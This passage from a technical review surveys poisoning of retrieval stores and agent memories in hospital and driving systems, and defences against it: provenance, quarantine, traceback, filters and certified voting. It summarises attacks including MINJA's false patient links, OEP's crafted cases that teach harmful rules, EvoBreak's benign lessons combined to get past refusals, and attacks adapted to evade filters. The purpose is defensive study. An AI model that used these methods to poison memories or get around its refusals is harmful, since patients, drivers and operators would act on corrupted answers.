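Human reviewers can consider whether a record is true. Andersen, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *D-RAG*, proposed dividing a knowledge base among communities of experts, each responsible for one subject. A new record goes through five steps:

1. A member proposes the record with its sources, and proves membership of the community without revealing which member it is.
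2. The other members compare the record with the sources.
3. Each member casts an encrypted vote, 1 to accept or 0 to reject.
4. The members' software adds up the votes without decrypting any single one.
5. If at least 70% of the members accept, the system stores the record and writes hashes of the record and its sources to a blockchain.

The secret count in step 4 works because the software encodes a vote v as gᵛ, where g is a fixed public number. Multiplying the encoded votes adds the exponents:

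g^v₁ × g^v₂ × … × g^vₘ = g^(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) = g^V

The encryption allows this multiplication while the votes are still secret. The members jointly decrypt only the product, then find the total V by trying the few possible values from 0 to m.

Anonymity is meant to reduce bias, as in double-blind peer review, but it weakens provenance. The log shows that a member proposed a record but not which member, so if one turns out to be malicious, the operator cannot use the log to find that member's other proposals.

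Voting protects best when the experts' mistakes are independent. If each of ten experts has a 20% chance of missing a given error, the chance that seven or more miss it is about 0.09%. But D-RAG's reviewers compare a proposal with the sources the proposer chose. If those sources are fabricated, all ten may make the same mistake, and the chance of error could be as high as 20%. Reviewers should therefore look for at least one source the proposer did not supply.

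Andersen and colleagues tested speed and document ranking, but not resistance to poisoning. The cryptographic steps for a proposal and its votes took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 participants, but the experts' reading would take far longer. A hospital could plausibly hold such a vote on a new treatment guideline, but not on every case that EHRAgent stores when a nurse asks a question.

### Proof-Carrying Answers

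Provenance can also cover the path from stored records to the answer. Xu and colleagues describe Proof-Carrying Answers, a 2025 design by Shivani Shukla and Himanshu Joshi, as doing this cryptographically. One way to build such a link is to hash every record the model received, hash the answer, and sign the list of hashes. An auditor can later confirm which records were in the model's input and that nobody has altered them or the answer since.

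*ProvenAI* (2026) points out that this kind of proof can miss uncited passages that shape the answer, even when every document is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved. For example, a medical assistant might retrieve five passages and cite two sound ones, while a planted third passage changes the dose it recommends. The signed list should therefore include everything the system retrieved, not only what the answer cites. Even a complete list proves only which evidence the model had, so a false record that entered the store with valid provenance would appear in the proof as valid evidence.

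### Quarantine for new records

A quarantine is a holding area that the retriever does not search. Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend one for chunks that a detector finds suspicious, although their prototype only records the detector's verdict and adds the chunk to the knowledge base anyway. An operator could go further and hold every new record until there is specific evidence for it, such as an independent second source for a document or a successful test for an experience record. After a crash, RESPOND stores untested corrections with full confidence, so these are obvious candidates for such a rule.

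The evidence used to check a record has to come from outside the model that proposed it. Otherwise, the check may fail, as Sunil and colleagues' trust scores did.

Holding a record back helps only if someone or something examines it in the meantime. Delaying a Wikipedia snapshot by a day lets volunteers catch more vandalism because they are reading the articles. In an agent's private memory, an entry may go unread until a query retrieves it, so releasing it automatically after a week would only postpone the attack.

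Delay also creates a safety risk, because a notice of a closed road or a recalled medicine loses much of its value while it is in quarantine. An operator could admit such notices immediately if the responsible authority has signed them, and give each one an expiry date so that it needs confirmation later.

### Two proposed checks for driving and hospital records

The following checks are proposals. The studies of Agent-Driver, SARAD, RESPOND and EHRAgent did not test either one as a defence against false records.

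#### Replaying a driving experience

Before storing an experience, the operator could recreate the scene in a simulator, carry out the recorded action, and change one detail of the scene at a time. This would show which details the action depends on.

A record might describe a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared because a pedestrian is standing 12 metres ahead. The car stops after v² / 2a = 100 / 10 = 10 metres. Suppose a second car is following 8 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 10 more while braking, so it needs a gap of at least 10 metres to avoid hitting the first.

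| Simulated scene | Result of braking | Result of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, nobody behind | Stops 2 metres short | Hits the pedestrian after 1.2 seconds |
| Clear road, nobody behind | Needless stop | No collision |
| Clear road, car 8 metres behind | Collision from behind | No collision |
| Pedestrian ahead, car 8 metres behind | Collision from behind | Hits the pedestrian |

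Stopping is right in the original scene but wrong when the road is clear. The system could store the record with the condition that a person or obstacle is in the car's path, and the agent would have to confirm this condition before braking. Testing records in changed scenes matters because Chen and colleagues used real stops for their planted driving records, all of which might have passed a check that replayed only the original scene.

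This check depends on an accurate recording. If the car's sensors missed the pedestrian, the simulator shows an empty road and the check rejects a sound record. An attacker who can edit the recording could add a pedestrian who was never there. The simulated drivers must also react to the stop, unlike the traffic in a nuScenes recording. The number of simulation runs required limits how many details the operator can vary. Changing ten details one at a time takes 11 runs, including the original, but testing every combination of two values for each takes 1,024.

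#### Testing a claimed change of patient identity

A separate program with a read-only account would check each new case against the hospital's register of patient identities to catch the false links that MINJA plants.

Let q be the patient number in the question and c the number in the code that the agent wrote. Let R(q) be the number under which the register now lists that patient. If the hospital has not merged or moved the file, R(q) is simply q. The case passes only if:

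c = R(q)

Any claim in the text about identity must also agree with the register. Suppose the hospital merged file 1047 into file 2210 in May and made no other changes.

| Number in the question | Number in the code | Claim in the text | Number in the register | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1047 | 2210 | 1047 is now 2210 | 2210 | Pass |
| 1047 | 3391 | 1047 is now 3391 | 2210 | Reject |
| 3391 | 1047 | None | 3391 | Reject |
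| 3391 | 3391 | 3391 is now 1047 | 3391 | Reject, because the claim is false |

The last row shows a correct answer stored with a false claim, a kind of case that may have passed Sunil and colleagues' answer checks.

Finding such claims in free text is error-prone. A safer design would replace the patient number with a placeholder in the question and the code, and discard any text the code does not need. The stored case would then show how to find a patient's last potassium reading without linking any two patients. The system would look up the current number each time it ran the code, so a mistaken merge would stop affecting results once the hospital reversed it.

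Checking records against the register cannot detect a swapped medicine, which MINJA also achieved, or code that reads the wrong table. Detecting these problems requires other references, such as the hospital's list of medicines and a set of test patients with known answers.

### Tracing a bad output to its record

Any check will miss some false records. When a clinician or engineer notices a wrong output, the operator has to find the record that caused it.

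*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question and an incorrect answer to it. The system retrieves the highest-ranked texts for the question and uses a language model to judge which of them are responsible for the answer. It removes those texts and repeats the retrieval until the model flags none of the top-k texts as poisoned, because removing some planted records lets others move up. With 12 planted records and a top-k of five, retrieving them all takes at least three rounds. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a reported detection accuracy above 97%.

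RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), scores each suspected text by combining its retrieval rank, its relevance to the question and its influence on the answer. It then clusters the scores to separate poisoned texts from genuine ones.

#### Token attribution

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, developed a method called TRACE that runs before the model answers and does not need to know the wrong answer. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the model's tendency to begin a confident reply:

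influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

Here x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the document's tokens, y is a fixed opening phrase for an answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to that phrase. The gradient ∇ measures how much the logarithm of this probability changes when xᵢ changes slightly.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in several documents. Then it repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of y. If the same influential tokens recur, it raises an alert. The phrase is often the false answer the attacker wanted, so the operator can search the store for it.

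The researchers tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG's planted passages with six small open models and compared it with RAGForensics on three of those models. The table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| Model | Attacks found, TRACE | Attacks found, RAGForensics | Time per question, TRACE | Time per question, RAGForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0% | 95.9% | 1.2 s | 9.0 s |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 9.1 s | 17.2 s |
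| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 91.8% | 1.1 s | 5.8 s |

These figures come from TRACE's most sensitive setting, and the comparison does not cover false alarms. With a balanced setting, TRACE found about 88% of attacks on these three models and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 retrieves poisoned passages, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it finds. It is therefore more useful for investigating an answer that someone already doubts than for screening every question.

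Agreement among honest sources makes false alarms more common. For 17 clean questions with at least three passages supporting the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell genuine agreement from malicious agreement. It also depends on repetition across at least three documents, so a single planted record would not cause an alert by itself. One record was enough for some attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The calculation needs access to the model's internal parameters, which companies that sell online access to a model generally do not give.

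#### From one chunk to its supplier

An investigator who has identified a suspicious chunk can use a provenance record to trace its source. RAGtrap computes the chunk's hash and looks it up in an index, without using a language model. A second index lists everything else the same supplier contributed. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's evaluation, deleting by supplier removed no genuine chunks, whereas deleting whole documents also removed sound passages.

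The lookup fails if the text has changed by even one character since admission. It also gives no result if two suppliers provided identical text, because the tool does not select one of them. Kapelinski and Kreutz therefore advise operators to log the identifier of every chunk an answer used, so an investigator can read the exact chunk from the store.

### Withdrawing a record and everything derived from it

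Suppose a hospital's store holds 12 chunks of a paper that its journal has retracted. The agent has written a summary that combines two of the chunks with a sound guideline, and three experience records are based on the summary's advice. Deleting the 12 chunks leaves the summary and the three records in the store, and none of them has the same hash as the original text.

The operator needs the smallest set W that contains the bad record and also contains every entry derived from a member of W. Finding this set requires the software to note the parents of each summary, rule and experience record at the time it writes them. A full withdrawal could then follow these steps:

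1. Block the bad record from retrieval at once, and quarantine the supplier's other records.
2. Find every entry in W.
3. Delete the affected chunks, their embeddings, and any cached search results or answers.
4. Write summaries again from the sources that remain, and test the derived experience records again or delete them.
5. Rebuild the indexes and repeat the question that exposed the error, along with other questions on the subject.
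6. Use the logs to find earlier answers and actions that relied on W.

Rewriting the summary in step 4 keeps the guideline's sound advice, which deleting the summary would lose. RAGtrap supplies the identifiers needed to remove chunks, but the surrounding software must handle caches and old versions. Step 6 may matter most to a patient, because correcting the store does not change a wrong dose in an existing treatment plan.

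### Records that pass every individual check

A record can have a known author and be unaltered and accurate, yet still cause harm when used in a different situation or alongside other records. Two studies from 2026 present attacks that exploit this weakness.

#### Correct cases that do not transfer

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that write themselves general rules from past cases. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual cases. Each contains a method that works in that case but seldom elsewhere, and a plausible warning that disaster will follow if the agent does not use it. The agent turns these cases into a broad rule and applies it to ordinary tasks. In the medical example, the agent learned to prefer the diagnosis with the most severe possible consequences, then diagnosed dengue fever in a patient who had chikungunya.

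The researchers submitted ten such cases and tested the agents on 350 medical exam questions.

| Model and agent software | No memory | Memory of ordinary cases | Memory after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple agent | 84.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o, LangChain | 83.7% | 85.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |

Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they reflect more thoroughly. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than GPT-4o on medical questions but more on mathematics, where its score fell from 98.9% to 28.6%. The two models also ran in different agent software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

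The attack depended mostly on the warnings. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 52.0% of medical questions when the cases included warnings, and on 10.3% when they contained only a problem and a solution. It worked best when every case in the batch came from the attacker, and had little effect when the agent reflected mostly on ordinary cases. An operator could therefore limit how many cases from one user enter a single round of reflection.

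A language model that screened inputs and memories for false, illogical or harmful content worked much better against the older attacks than against OEP. In the mathematics test, it lowered MINJA's success rate from 68.9% to 14.9% and AgentPoison's from 46.3% to 5.7%, but OEP's only from 59.1% to 40.3%. A medical screener might do somewhat better against the two published medical examples, because their solutions are wrong and checking them would expose the conflict with the correct answers in the attached warnings.

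Two defences directly addressed when a rule applies. When the agent searched for a wider range of cases before writing a rule, the attack's success rate in the medical setting fell from 52.0% to 27.4%. When several agents debated the proposed rule, it fell to 21.4%. Like the driving replay, both defences involve looking for situations where the lesson fails.

#### Harmless records that combine

EvoBreak, the attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, tries to make an agent comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The attacker submits a series of harmless tasks, reads the lesson the agent saves from each, and chooses the next task to fill any remaining gap. In a new session, the attacker makes a reworded request that draws on all the lessons together.

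The attack succeeded in 86.1% of tests on average across two agent designs and two models, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The rewording alone does not explain this, because on one benchmark with Llama, the reworded request succeeded in about 26% to 31% of tests without the stored lessons and 87% to 91% with them. Deleting some of the lessons sharply reduced success, which is further evidence that the lessons worked in combination.

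The attacker in this study can read what the agent saves, which a hospital could hide from users. The attacker's goal also differs from causing a false diagnosis or a needless stop, so the 86.1% does not estimate the risk of those harms. But any admission check has to deal with records that are harmful in combination. Reviewing 700 records one at a time takes 700 checks, while reviewing every pair takes 244,650. A driving store of 23,000 records has about 264 million pairs, and a harmful combination may involve more than two records.

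An operator can instead test the agent before and after adding a batch of records, as Jia and Li's driving results suggest. If the agent does worse on a fixed set of driving scenes or patient questions after the batch is added, the operator can reject the whole batch without knowing which combination of records was responsible. The test can reveal only problems that its scenes or questions cover.

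### The shortage of research on protecting the store

In Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 of the 64 attack papers target the knowledge base before retrieval, but only four of the 56 defence papers protect it at that stage. Of the other defence papers, 12 act during retrieval, 21 act afterwards, and 19 control access or protect privacy. Two of the four that protect the knowledge base, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, concern the admission and provenance of records. The other two, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, trace a bad answer after it has been given.

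From 552 eligible works, the researchers chose 135 that they considered representative and counted each only under its main purpose. The four would therefore not include a paper whose method signs documents but mainly filters search results. The survey covers work up to April 2026, so it leaves out the blockchain-based TrustRAG. Even so, the gap between 42 and four is too large for classification alone to explain.

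The survey also gives a reason to work on this stage, since many later defences look for odd or isolated text, while newer attacks use fluent passages that fit the rest of the store. Xu and colleagues recommend relying more on provenance, behaviour across many queries, and a record's causal influence on the answer.

### Rules and standards

Current rules cover parts of this problem, but the main ones for AI, medical software and vehicles don't set a specific test for records entering an agent's memory.

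Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data, which does not clearly include a store that an agent searches while working. The broader requirement that systems resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs would be easier to apply to such a store. For systems that keep learning after release, the article also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem similar to an agent copying its own mistakes.

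The Act as adopted applied these duties to stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so developers should check the current legal text. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which are covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules.

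In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on how it interprets this condition. Showing a doctor the source helps only if the doctor can tell whether it is reliable, which is difficult with a retracted paper or a subtly altered report.

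US law requires manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and supply a list of software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also recommends protecting data integrity. The component list would name the database program but would not describe the cases stored in it.

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers in the countries that apply it to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. Its list of protective measures includes verifying the authenticity and integrity of messages the vehicle receives. Regulation 156 requires similar protection for software updates, along with records of software versions. A driving memory that the manufacturer sends as an update would probably fall under these rules, but they would not prevent the manufacturer from signing a memory that contains bad driving advice.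 It is unclear whether a record that the car writes itself counts as an update.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, comes closest to naming the problem. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications recommends tracking the origin of data, validating unverified sources and keeping versions of datasets. Its 2026 list for AI agents includes memory and context poisoning as a separate risk. Both lists are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires a hospital or carmaker to follow them.

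## Filtering and voting over retrieved records

Few systems check records before storing them, so an operator may want to add a defence between the retriever and the language model. A filter removes retrieved records that look suspicious, while a voting method limits how much any one record can change the answer. Some voting methods have a mathematical proof of this limit, but every such proof assumes that most of the retrieved records are sound.

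### The signals that filters use

| Signal | What the filter measures | Why fluent false text can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | How improbable the text is (its perplexity) | A language model writes highly probable prose |
| Word overlap | How much of the text repeats the question and its answer | A paraphrase repeats fewer words |
| Clustering | Whether several records have unusually similar embeddings | Varied passages do not form a tight group |
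| Sensitivity to masking | How far the similarity score falls when some words are hidden | A relevant false statement depends on the same words as a true one |
| Internal model activity | How the model's internal values respond to a record | A plausible false passage can affect the model much as a true one does |

Perplexity filters can detect text that an attacker has optimised into gibberish. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured an average perplexity of 143 for genuine documents from the Natural Questions store and 5,726 for gibberish aimed at one retriever. However, malicious documents reworded with a language model averaged only 74, so a threshold low enough to reject them would also reject a typical genuine document.

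Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter based on word overlap. A small language model first answers the question from one passage alone. The filter then counts the words in the passage that match the question or this answer, and divides by the number of different words in the passage. If only exact matches count, the false Mill Road record ("The speed limit on Mill Road is 50 km/h") scores 9/9 (1.0) and the true one ("Since March, drivers on Mill Road must keep to 30 km/h") scores 5/11 (0.45), so the filter would correctly suspect the false record. But if the council had written "The speed limit on Mill Road is 30 km/h", the true record would also score 1.0.

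Edemacu and colleagues point out that detectors based on internal activity, like TRACE, need access to the model's internals.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two filters that work inside the retriever, before any text reaches the main language model. Both target text that an attacker adds to a document to raise its rank.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than the model needs and hides a few words at a time in each one. If hiding a phrase lowers the document's similarity to the query by at least a set threshold, the filter deletes the phrase. It then ranks the documents again. For example, an irrelevant document might score 0.80 with an added phrase and 0.55 without it. With a threshold of 0.10, RAGMask would delete the phrase, and the document would probably drop out of the top-k.

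RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of every possible set of k fragments, runs a search with each set, and keeps the documents that appear most often. A document split into five fragments has ten possible sets of three. If two fragments contain planted text, three sets include both, six include one, and one includes neither. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging makes a single planted fragment harmless, in which case the seven sets with at most one outvote the other three. If three fragments contain planted text, seven sets include at least two of them, and the defence can fail.

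The tests covered four retrievers and two question collections, one general and one about finance. An attack counted as successful if the retriever returned at least one planted document. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask kept more of the genuine results. RAGPart does most of its computation in advance, although in this example it stores ten embeddings per document instead of one. RAGMask runs the embedding model many times for each query.

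The attackers in these tests added text to randomly chosen, irrelevant documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a relevant false statement, such as "Berlin is the capital of France." Hiding "capital of France" would lower a true statement's score just as much. *MemLineage* (2026) identifies a similar gap for summaries, because one that an agent writes from a malicious source can look exactly like an honest one.

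### TRIS and GuardRAG

TRIS and GuardRAG both group the retrieved passages by similarity. TRIS keeps the largest group, whereas GuardRAG may remove a large group if its members are too similar.

#### TRIS

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The system retrieves 50 passages, re-embeds them with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. It then removes any passage whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. For the third check, the system has a language model answer the question from its own knowledge and removes passages that clearly contradict that answer. By default, it uses this slower check only when the other two disagree.

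Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from each collection, with five PoisonedRAG passages per question.

| Result | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Correct answers, no attack or defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |

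Most of the improvement came from the check for a repeated question, which by itself lowered attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. A simulated attacker who knew about the defence then paraphrased the question. The planted passages still ranked well, and the repeated-question check caught almost none of them. With only the first two checks, this attack succeeded for 32% of Natural Questions items, compared with 45% without a defence. Using the third check on every question lowered the rate to 15% but added about 16 to 19 seconds to each.

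The third check depends on knowledge from the model's training, and it removed nothing on ten questions about events after that training. TRIS also needs a large set of passages to form useful clusters. When the system retrieved only five passages, the attack succeeded for 85% to 93% of questions.

#### GuardRAG

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, started from the observation that passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another more than genuine passages do. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest. It then scores each cluster of three or more:

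suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) / average distance from the cluster's centre

The system deletes the cluster with the highest score. Against five PoisonedRAG passages, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer to none of the questions from Natural Questions or HotpotQA and to 6% of those from MS-MARCO.

A filter can misclassify correct passages as an attack when they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean store, GuardRAG deleted many of them and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Hospital guidelines that give the same advice in different words could form a similar cluster. An attacker who plants only one or two passages may avoid deletion, since the method never deletes a cluster of fewer than three.

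Jiao and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to evade the defence. The first split the planted passages into two groups. This had little effect, and the attack succeeded for 6% of questions. The second used feedback from GuardRAG to choose more varied passages and succeeded for 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence.

### RobustRAG

Voting methods do not need to identify which passage is false. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, works in three steps:

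1. The system retrieves k passages and separates them, usually into groups of one.
2. The language model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The system combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each one.

When the model reads each passage separately, an instruction or false claim in one cannot affect how it reads another. For multiple-choice questions, the system chooses the answer with the most votes.

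#### An example with five passages

Suppose a system retrieves five genuine passages about Mill Road, and each one leads the model to choose 30 km/h. An attacker then adds passages that all support 50 km/h and rank high enough to push out genuine ones. Let v₁ be the number of remaining genuine votes for the leading answer, v₂ the number for its closest rival, and m the number of malicious passages. The result is guaranteed if:

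v₁ − v₂ > m

| Malicious passages | Genuine votes for 30 km/h | Lead among genuine votes | Guaranteed? | Worst result (30 vs 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes, because 4 > 1 | 4–1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes, because 3 > 2 | 3–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | No | 2–3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No | 0–5 |

The guarantee holds for two malicious passages but not for three. It can fail with fewer if the genuine passages disagree. Suppose one of five retrieved passages is malicious. Of the four genuine ones, two support 30 km/h, one is an old notice that supports 50 km/h, and one is about the library and gives no answer. Among the genuine passages, 30 km/h then leads by only one vote, which the malicious passage can cancel.

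#### Open questions

A simple vote works badly for free text because it counts "30 km/h" and "drivers must keep to 30" as different answers, though both give the same limit. One version of RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It then asks the model to answer again from the most common keywords, without the passages. If ten passages all produce an answer, the standard setting keeps keywords that appear in at least two answers.

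Under this rule, one malicious passage cannot introduce a new keyword, but it can give a second vote to a borderline keyword, meaning one that appeared once. The certification procedure therefore generates the model's response for every combination of borderline keywords and certifies the answer only if all the responses are correct. If there are more than 15 borderline keywords, the question is counted as uncertified.

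Another version has the model compute next-token probabilities from each passage separately, then adds them up for each token. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

#### What certified accuracy means

Certified robustness is a proof that the output stays correct if at most a stated number of retrieved records are malicious. Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per collection, retrieving ten passages for each question and allowing one of them to be malicious. The ranges below cover two 2023 models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and both ways of combining free-text answers.

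| Question type | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, RealtimeQA | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Open questions, RealtimeQA | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Open questions, Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

A certified accuracy of 71% means that the system would answer at least 71% of these test questions correctly whatever the attacker wrote in one passage, even if the attacker knew every detail of the defence. Real attacks may do less damage. On the open RealtimeQA questions, the keyword version with Mistral had a certified accuracy of 38% but answered 72% correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack.

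The 71% figure applies to a particular model and store, so it is not the chance that a new question in another setting will be answered safely. Calculating it also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, which an operator does not have when a user asks something new. The scoring counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also contains a wrong one.

In other tests with Mistral, certified accuracy fell gradually as the number of malicious passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten were malicious. The extra model calls made the system 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each call processes only one short passage.

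Answering from one passage at a time also fails when the answer depends on several passages, as in the question about Julius Caesar and tomatoes. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and applying the defense to each separately.

### ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG

#### Choosing documents that do not contradict one another

RobustRAG's keyword step discards much of the detail in a passage. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of it by using the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another and gives their full text to the main model. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

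The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini when one of ten documents contains a malicious instruction.

| Method | No attack | Malicious document ranked first | Malicious document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy without an attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was larger for written biographies, where it scored 80.1 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61.2. The undefended system scored 81.0. For ten documents, the method needs ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and a final answer. The work of finding the largest consistent set of documents doubles with every extra document, so for 50 documents Shen and colleagues instead take 20 small samples, favouring higher-ranked documents, and compare the answers from each sample.

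Its proof covers the selection of documents, not the final answer. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. The checker was about 91% accurate on a standard test but only 70.2% on deliberately difficult examples, so an attacker may be able to write text that it misjudges.

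Shen and colleagues designed the method for web search, where companies have spent decades making high ranks hard to fake. In an ordinary knowledge base, a passage may rank high only because an attacker wrote it to match the question. Suppose two planted Mill Road passages rank first and second, and two true ones third and fourth. The two sets are the same size, so the method selects the higher-ranked, planted pair. Xiang and colleagues had deliberately ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it.

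#### Limiting the change in an embedding

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares sets of passages by their embeddings instead of asking the model a separate question for each passage. In its main setup, the system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and finds the set closest to the majority of the others. It then combines the embeddings of those three passages into a weighted average for the answering stage.

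The proof requires more than half of the sets to be free of planted text. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, which is enough. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. If 12 passages were retrieved, the guarantee would hold with two planted passages, because 120 of the 220 sets would be clean.

When this condition holds, the proof bounds the angle by which poisoning can move the combined embedding. It does not guarantee a correct answer, and the bounds in the experiments were loose. With Mistral on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. In the simplified Mill Road example, the embeddings of the true and false speed limits are only 0.53 radians apart, so a bound of 1.23 would allow poisoning to move the combined embedding from one to the other.

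Measured attack success was still low. The next table gives Tan and colleagues' results for Mistral under PoisonedRAG when about 20% of the retrieved passages were planted.

| Method | NQ, correct | NQ, attack success | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

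On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG stopped more attacks than RobustRAG but gave far fewer correct answers. Without an attack, PRA-RAG scored 49% on HotpotQA in this comparison, against 55% for the undefended system. Another table in the paper gives 38% for PRA-RAG in the same setting. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per Natural Questions (NQ) item, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. With GPT-5-mini, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 0% to 9% of questions, depending on the collection.

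| Method | What the proof covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The answer stays correct | The genuine passages agree strongly enough to outweigh a stated number of malicious ones |
| ReliabilityRAG | The selected documents are probably all genuine | At most a fifth are malicious, and the contradiction checker is accurate enough |
| PRA-RAG | The combined embedding moves by no more than a calculated angle | More than half of the possible sets contain no planted passage |

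Only RobustRAG provides certified robustness in the sense of a guaranteed correct output.

### When planted records form the majority

Jiao and colleagues compared these methods when an attacker had planted three or five passages among ten candidates. The table shows attack success on HotpotQA.

| Method | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama 2 13B, 3 planted | Llama 2 13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
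| No defence | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

With five planted passages and GPT-4o, both voting methods did worse than using no defence. A false answer that half the passages support can win a vote when the genuine passages are irrelevant or disagree. GuardRAG did much better in this test because the planted passages formed the kind of tight cluster it was built to remove.

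Voting cannot help when every retrieved record is planted, which AgentPoison was designed to produce and usually did. A unanimous vote would then make the false answer look especially reliable. Retrieving more records may bring in genuine ones, but the attacker can respond by planting more, and in a small patient-record memory a larger top-k can itself bring in the planted cases.

The assumption that most retrieved records are correct can also fail without an attack. Most notices about a road may predate a change in its speed limit, and several articles may repeat an error from the same source. A question about a patient's latest blood test may have only one relevant record, so one false record is enough to tie the vote.

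An operator could make voting harder to manipulate by giving each independent supplier one vote, however many passages it contributed, and by limiting how many places in the top-k one supplier can fill. An attacker would then need to control several suppliers instead of writing several passages. This defense depends on accurate records of which supplier each passage came from, and the studies above did not test it.

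### Voting over experience records

A factual question usually has one right answer, but a driving situation may allow several safe actions. Suppose a car is approaching a slow lorry and the agent retrieves five experience records. Three are genuine, and each gives a different action (slowing down, moving left or moving right). The other two are planted, and both give a sudden stop. The stop wins with two votes, although most of the records are sound. Averaging the actions is no safer, because the average of moving left and moving right is driving straight at the lorry.

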